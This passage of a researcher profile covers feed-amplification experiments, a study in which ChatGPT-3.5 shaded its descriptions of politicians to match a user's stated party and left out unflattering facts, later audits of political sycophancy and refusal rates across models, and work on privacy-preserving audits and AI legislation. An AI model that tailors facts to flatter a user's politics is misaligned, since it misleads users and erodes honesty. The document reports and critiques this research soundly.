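*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that this happens. In the summer of 2023, X users were randomly assigned to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid to use it for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. This change in who they followed also affected their chronological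 feeds, which then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, because they kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. This helps explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no change in political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues urged caution about their feed data, since only 599 participants recorded their feeds at the end. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently from everyone else.

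Their results support Lum and Lazovich's mechanism but not the complete cancellation in the simulation. Conservative posts were still about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. A chronological baseline therefore gives a usable estimate of what ranking does now, but it is not equivalent to a platform without algorithms.

### Exposure and inequality as replacements

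Lum and Lazovich proposed replacing amplification with two measures, because the term covers two concerns. For harmful content, they suggested "algorithmic exposure", a count of how many people see it. If a post is dangerous, it matters little whether a chronological feed would have shown it too.

They suggested measuring unfair differences between authors as "algorithmic inequality", using measures such as those from Lazovich's Twitter work. A platform would track these alongside readers' satisfaction, so that it did not equalize exposure by showing people posts they disliked. They also considered checking each model separately for bias, but warned that models that are fair individually can still produce an unfair result together.

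Without a baseline, a rise in harmful impressions could come from a change in the platform's ranking or from users posting more harmful material, and the count alone cannot separate the two. Dropping the baseline also creates a legal difficulty. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) had already argued in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* that chronological feeds are not neutral, since they reward frequent posting and offer no defence against spam. But they also warned that a law that treats amplification as mere distribution amounts to banning types of content, and could violate the First Amendment in the United States.

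One of their alternatives was to state the comparison in full, by reporting how much more reach the content had under system U than it would have had under system V. This keeps the causal question without claiming that V is neutral. It seems better than abandoning baselines altogether when investigating what a ranking change does. Exposure counts are more useful for deciding where to look for harm.

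### Telling ChatGPT the user's politics

Lazovich's other project studied a chatbot rather than feeds. The single-author 2023 paper *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* tested whether ChatGPT-3.5 described public figures differently depending on the user's politics. A filter bubble forms when people mostly receive information that fits their existing views. Affective polarization is hostility towards people on the other political side.

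Lazovich described the user's politics in the system prompt, the background instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's message. The simpler version of the experiment labeled the user a Democrat or a Republican, and the finer version placed the user at one of five points from "very liberal" to "very conservative". Lazovich then asked the model about 9 presidential candidates, 101 senators and 39 media outlets, one at a time, though the finer version left out the candidates. Because the model's answers vary, Lazovich ran each combination 100 times, producing nearly 100,000 answers in all.

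A second, smaller model then scored how positive each answer was. With few exceptions, Republican and Democratic politicians scored higher when the user was described as belonging to the same party. Right-leaning media outlets scored much higher with Republican users, left-leaning outlets scored somewhat higher with Democratic users, and outlets in the centre showed no significant difference.

In the finer version, scores fell as the political distance between the user and the subject grew. They fell more for politicians and outlets to the right of the user than for those to the left. Lazovich did not establish why. The model may have had a general political leaning, or its training data may have contained more negative material about the right-leaning names.

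Some answers also differed in which facts they included. The most positive description of Donald Trump, written for a Republican, did not mention his impeachments, while the most negative, written for a Democrat, said that the House had impeached him twice. An answer about Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith for a Republican omitted her remark about attending a public hanging. The prompt contained no instruction to adapt the answers.

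But these examples are the extremes, and Lazovich did not count how often the model left out such facts. The scoring model could choose only between positive and negative, so an accurate sentence about a scandal could count as hostility. Average scores for senators stayed above 0.85 out of 1 for users of both parties, which means that most answers were positive. The experiment also had no version without a political label, so it cannot show whether the model flattered one side's politicians, criticised the other's, or both.

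The design supports even fewer conclusions about real users. Few people start a chat by stating their party, and a model may treat that information in a developer's system prompt as a hint about what to write. Lazovich read some of the most extreme answers closely, but did not recruit participants to see how the answers affected them. Lazovich therefore found a difference in tone that could contribute to polarization, but did not measure polarization.

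### What newer models do

ChatGPT-3.5 is now an old model, and later researchers have filled some of these gaps. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested whether a model needs to be told the user's party. They gave ChatGPT-4o a user's opinions on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programs, either through its settings or through its memory of earlier chats. In new chats, they asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers followed the politics those opinions implied. Answers to the Republican-leaning user used the words "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic-leaning user used "democracy" and "global" more often. The study was small and relied largely on the researchers' reading of the answers.

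Lazovich tested only labels. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) later varied labels and opinions independently. It found that each can affect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, but that their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

Even a prompt that leaves out the user's politics may not provide a neutral comparison. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), based on 30,990 responses from six models, argues that a model's answers to a standard political questionnaire partly depend on who it infers is asking. Chatbot researchers thus face a version of the baseline problem that Lum and Lazovich described for social media.

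The most detailed comparison of recent systems shows large differences between companies. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations in which the user revealed a view through small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models scored the answers. On abortion, the scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if it laid out both sides without taking one:

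- GPT-5.5 refused only 7% of the time. Its answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones.
- Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, and refused 97% of the time with everyone else.
- Grok 4.3 refused 85% of the time. When it did answer, its average ranged from 4.05 for strongly liberal users to 0.07 for strongly conservative ones.
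- Gemma 4, an open model from Google, refused every time.

All six systems adapted to the user when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so Timoneda concluded that their restraint on politics reflects a policy rather than an inability to adapt. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave every user much the same answer. The estimates for Claude and Grok on abortion are less certain because they are based on the few answers in which those systems took a position. Timoneda asked for opinions, whereas Lazovich asked for descriptions, so the results do not show whether newer models still omit unflattering facts about politicians.

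Training can make this behaviour stronger or weaker. For one test in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained models on preferences labelled as coming from Democrats or Republicans. Afterwards, switching the user's party changed 19–24% of one model's answers to new questions, but only 3–4% of another's.

They also trained separate copies of a model on feedback from simulated audiences that were mostly Democratic or mostly Republican. The copies came to disagree on 12–41% of politically divisive questions, depending on the model. In a smaller experiment, pooling the feedback from both audiences cut disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%. As with the follow graph, users' past choices can affect what the system shows later users.

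These studies support Lazovich's general warning that personalized chatbots can give different answers to people with different politics, but they do not show that the pattern in ChatGPT-3.5 is a fixed property of language models. Timoneda found differences even between two versions of Grok, with the newer one no longer moving towards liberal users on abortion.

### Responsible AI and ordinary engineering

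In the Northeastern profile, Lazovich called the supposed competition between responsible AI and "standard" AI a "false dichotomy", because many responsible practices also make a model "better and more robust". They said that machine-learning engineers often felt unqualified to think about ethics, but that nobody needs to master a theory of justice before adopting better habits. They described their approach as turning long-standing academic concepts into tools that people in industry can use.

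Parts of Lazovich's career fit this view. Removing duplicate functions at Draper made the test of a bug detector more honest and more useful. An engineer who checks whether a chatbot changes its facts to suit the user is also checking its accuracy.

The view is hardest to defend where a system does what its owner wants and still causes harm. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports an experiment on Twitter's ranking, which favoured posts likely to get a reaction. Compared with a chronological feed, it showed users more angry posts and more hostility towards the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose, which could support Lazovich's view, since a ranking that people dislike is a poor product. But Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm increased engagement, and a company that earns money from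 attention may reasonably regard such a system as a success, in which case better engineering would make it do more harm.

Even a company that put its users first would face conflicting goals. In the Twitter experiment, ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility but may have strengthened echo chambers. Lum and Lazovich described a "competing need" to keep readers satisfied while spreading exposure more evenly. Timoneda identified a similar trade-off for chatbots, where a direct answer can look partisan, an agreeable answer tells different people different things, and a refusal is less helpful.

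Lazovich said only that responsible AI and good engineering "often" coincide, which allows for this. The claim is persuasive for errors such as bad data and misleading tests, which a company has its own reasons to fix. When the harm is profitable, the company needs another reason to act, such as pressure from users or a legal duty.

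## Government, law and public records since Northeastern

Lazovich's next job was as an Emerging Technology Fellow with xD, a group at the US Census Bureau that recruits cohorts of technologists to try out new data tools. Their xD profile lists them in the 2023 cohort but gives no dates. They were at Northeastern in September 2023, so they probably started late that year. They were still a fellow in August 2024, when xD (2024) announced a talk of theirs, and they gave another as a bureau employee that October. The date they left is not public.

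### Auditing a model without sharing the data

At Twitter, the META team had measured inequality without demographic data because the company had none. The Census Bureau has a lot of this data, but law and policy often prevent it from sharing records about individuals. Another agency might therefore be unable to check whether its model makes more mistakes about one racial group than another.

Lazovich's best-documented project at the bureau, PERSEID, tried to solve this with a privacy-enhancing technology, meaning a method for getting answers from data without exposing the data itself. The bureau ran the project with 10x, a group at the General Services Administration. They used Private Join and Compute, an open-source protocol from Google that takes two lists of people and reveals only how many people are on both, plus a total for those people. xD's *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model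 auditing* (2025) shows how to turn this into a test of a model:

1. The Census Bureau makes a list of ID numbers for one demographic group. The other agency lists the people it tested its model on, with a 1 beside each correct prediction and a 0 beside each wrong one.
2. Each side scrambles its IDs with a secret key, and the other side scrambles them again with its own key. A person on both lists ends up with the same code on each, but neither side can work back from the code to the person.
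3. The agency encrypts its 1s and 0s in a form that the bureau can add up but not read. The bureau adds those that belong to matching codes and sends back the encrypted total.
4. The agency decrypts the total, K, and divides it by the number of matches, N. The result, K ÷ N, is the model's accuracy for that group.

*Official Statistics for Responsible AI* (Lazovich, Walton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The bureau's list for one group contains people 1, 2 and 3, and the agency tested its model on people 2, 3 and 901. People 2 and 3 are in both sets. The model was right about person 2 and wrong about person 3, so its accuracy for the group is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. The agency then repeats the calculation for every other group and compares the results. The same method would work for other measures, such as the share of each group that the model suspected of fraud.

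The team built a working demonstration on cloud.gov, the government's cloud service, and Lazovich presented it at a White House event for new AI staff in 2024, according to xD (2024). Much of the effort went into ordinary engineering. xD's *Privacy-preserving model auditing demo* (2025) explains that cloud.gov did not accept the type of outside connection the software used, so the demonstration needed an extra program to translate.

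*Measuring Demographic Disparities with Groupwise Private Set Intersection* (Lazovich, 2024) reports that interviews with potential users identified outside audits of machine-learning models as one application. The long-term plan was for the bureau to offer "Demographic Disparities as a Service" to trusted partners. But the demonstration used only public data, and there is no public evidence that any agency has used the tool on a model that makes real decisions.

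Encryption is one of several ways to protect the people in the data. *Enabling Third-Party Audits of Algorithmic Systems with Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (Walton and Lazovich, 2024) compared it with differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can infer much about any one person. The comparison used a simple model that predicted employment from census survey data. Noise gives a formal guarantee of privacy but makes the results less certain, which matters most for small groups. Suppose a model is right about 40 of the 50 people in a group. If the noise shifts that count by up to five, up or down, the measured accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. In a group of 50,000, the same shift would barely change the measured accuracy.

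Private Join and Compute gives exact answers but needs more computing power. Walton and Lazovich also warned that it is open to privacy attacks. For example, a dishonest agency could submit one real person's ID among hundreds of invented ones. If the number of matches was 1, the agency would know the person belonged to the group. The bureau could refuse to answer when there are very few matches, but an agency could still learn something by comparing two nearly identical requests. Walton and Lazovich concluded that no single technique was best.

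An audit of this kind also depends on the honesty of the model's owner, who supplies the 1s and 0s, because the protocol does not check that they are true. Other privacy-preserving systems also need the owner's cooperation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes software from OpenMined that lets researchers put questions to a model's owner, who must approve each one. These tools remove a common reason for refusing an audit, the risk to private data, but an owner can still refuse.

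### Law school and Brown

Lazovich was already studying the legal side of this problem, taking night classes at Northeastern for a JD, the standard American law degree, while working full-time. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, they hoped to use the degree to build "practical regulatory solutions for AI". In their spring 2026 interview with the Brown Data Science Institute, they expected to finish that April after four years.

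It is not certain that Lazovich finished on time. Northeastern Law Magazine (2026) reported that the law school held commencement for 308 graduates on April 24, but no public source confirms that Lazovich was one of them. Their biography at Brown still describes them as pursuing the degree, though it may be out of date.

The date they joined Brown is also unclear. In an announcement on March 3, 2026, Brown University (2026) called them an assistant professor of the practice, a post for people with professional experience, but Brown University's *31 accomplished scholars join Brown faculty as 2026-27 academic year begins* (2026) lists them among the new arrivals that September. That list probably includes people who had started during the previous academic year.

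Lazovich has taught Fairness and Automated Decision Making, a course shared with the computer science department. They were also developing the final project course for Brown's online master's program in data science, whose students are mostly working professionals. They proposed a course called Artificial Intelligence Law and Policy for fall 2026. It would cover privacy, discrimination, copyright, new regulations in the United States and abroad, and the legal theories under which someone harmed by an AI system might hold its maker or user liable. They planned to run it like a law school class but open it to students with technical backgrounds.

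There is no evidence that Lazovich held a fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Their biographies at Brown, xD and the Knight Institute do not mention one, and the center's list of incoming fellows for 2023–2024 does not include them. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the META team, was a fellow there that year.

### Reading bills with a fixed questionnaire

Lazovich told the Brown interviewer that they research remedies for people harmed by algorithms, "whether technical or legal". PERSEID is part of their technical work, and on the legal side they direct policy for CNTR AISLE, a project that tracks AI legislation across the United States. CNTR is Brown's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign, led by the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian.

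The project began in 2023, before Lazovich came to Brown, as state legislatures were introducing large numbers of AI bills. CNTR (2026) noted that some were substantial while others contained little about AI beyond the title. In March 2026 the team opened a public library of over 5,000 bills, about 100 of which students had analysed. CNTR said in the same announcement that more than 1,000 AI-related bills had been introduced over the previous three years, so the library may use a broader definition or cover a longer period.

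Students analyse the bills in the AI Legislation Lab, a remote program that, according to CNTR's *Legislation Lab*, accepts undergraduates from any university. Each student reads a bill and answers the same set of nearly 160 questions, most of them yes or no. In an early version of the set, which CNTR published in March 2025, the first question is whether the bill defines artificial intelligence or automated decision systems. Lazovich's policy team writes the questions and analyses the answers.

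Each scored bill has a public profile showing the percentage of questions the students answered "yes" on each topic, such as data protection or labor. The profile of Hawaii's HB 1782, a bill to protect minors from AI, shows many provisions on data protection and some on accountability. It also highlights a private right of action, which lets people sue over violations themselves instead of waiting for a government agency to act.

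The first group of students worked from January to May 2026. In August, CNTR (2026) reported that 25 of them had scored 136 bills in 12 weeks, with at least one graduate student and two undergraduates reading each bill. A second group, including 14 returning students, then started on longer bills.

A fixed questionnaire makes it possible to compare bills from different states, or successive drafts of the same bill. Having several readers should also catch some mistakes, though CNTR's August account gives no figure for how often they agreed. But the percentages count every provision equally. If there were 20 questions on data protection, a bill with eight minor reporting duties would score 40%. A bill that bans the sale of children's data and lets parents sue might score only 10%, yet it could easily do more for the people it covers.

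The first group's 136 bills are less than 3% of the library, and they may not be typical of the rest because the policy team chooses which bills to review. Many bills never become law, and the text of those that do cannot show whether anyone enforces them. CNTR says the lab aims to evaluate how effective AI policies are, but a list of provisions cannot establish that.

Venkatasubramanian told The Brown Daily Herald that the project was "not advocacy" (*Brown researchers launch database breaking down world of AI legislation*, 2026), and the team does not grade bills. Lazovich was more willing to judge them, telling the paper that the team should also think critically about "what should be in some of these bills" and then check whether it is there. These positions are compatible as long as readers remember that the team's questions about bills reflect a view of what matters, because the team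 can identify a missing provision only if someone thought to ask about it.

Lazovich hoped the library would help legislators draft laws by letting them look up how other states had handled the same issue. There is no public evidence yet that a legislature has used it this way.

The published findings come mostly from earlier stages of the project. Using the first version of the questionnaire, CNTR found that definitions of AI were becoming more similar, but that few bills defined generative AI. No bill covered every topic. Many dealt with accountability and bias, while data protection and labor received much less attention.

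In January 2026, the ACLU and CNTR (2026) published a computational analysis of 1,804 state and federal bills, far more than students could read. The researchers tracked how topics such as AI-generated content rose and fell from year to year, and compared bills to see how ideas and "template" language spread between states. Shared wording is good evidence of copying, but not of whether the copied provision works. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and three colleagues (2026) wrote the accompanying article in *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*. Lazovich was not among them.

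### Requesting records about public benefits

Lazovich's research group, the PANDORA Lab (Policy Advocacy and Novel Designs for the Oversight and Regulation of Algorithms), is trying to find out which automated systems governments already use in public benefits. States increasingly use these systems to decide who is eligible or look for fraud in programs such as SNAP (food aid), Medicaid (health coverage for people with low incomes) and unemployment insurance. Lazovich said there was very little documentation of which states use these tools or how.

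The lab files public-records requests under state laws to seek contracts and technical documentation from agencies across the country. CNTR's *Benefits Decoded* project page lists two main goals: to build a national database of which programs use algorithms and to what extent, and to research the legal duties that come with using them.

The legal research concerns procedural due process, the constitutional rule that governments must follow fair procedures before taking certain things away from people. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. A hearing is of limited use if nobody can explain why software flagged the recipient, or if the recipient does not know that software was involved. The lab hopes that better information and new legal arguments will help people challenge wrongful denials.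 This duty applies to governments and generally not to private companies, so the same argument would not have helped a Twitter user who thought the company's algorithm had treated them unfairly.

Earlier requests show that the success of a public records request depends heavily on the agency. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, sent more than a dozen requests to agencies in eleven states and the District of Columbia about fraud-prediction software from the company Pondera. Some states sent documents, but others had not yet responded when EPIC described the project.

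In another case, legal aid lawyers told EPIC about clients who asked for help with unemployment benefits in late 2020, many of whom received no money until late 2021. The lawyers largely blamed an algorithm. One item in their records request, which asked for every record since March 2020 containing the word "algo" or "algorithm", caused an uproar. One of the lawyers, De Liban, said the whole process of agency decision-making was "really weighted towards the agency".

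A contract can prove that a state bought a system, and usually shows who sold it, what it cost and what the seller promised, but it cannot show how often the system is wrong or whether staff routinely overrule it. A missing document proves even less, since the agency may have refused the request, searched for the wrong word or never written anything down. The database will therefore need to separate states that say they use no algorithm from states that did not answer, because otherwise the most open states could look like the heaviest users.

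Auditors could still use records to decide where to look. A contract for fraud-detection software does not show whether the software flags Black claimants more often than white ones, but a comparison like the one in PERSEID could, if the agency agreed to take part or a court ordered it to.

The lab is new, and in spring 2026 it consisted of Lazovich and a few students. Close to forty people had applied for its four summer places. As of late 2026, the lab had not published a database or any other results.
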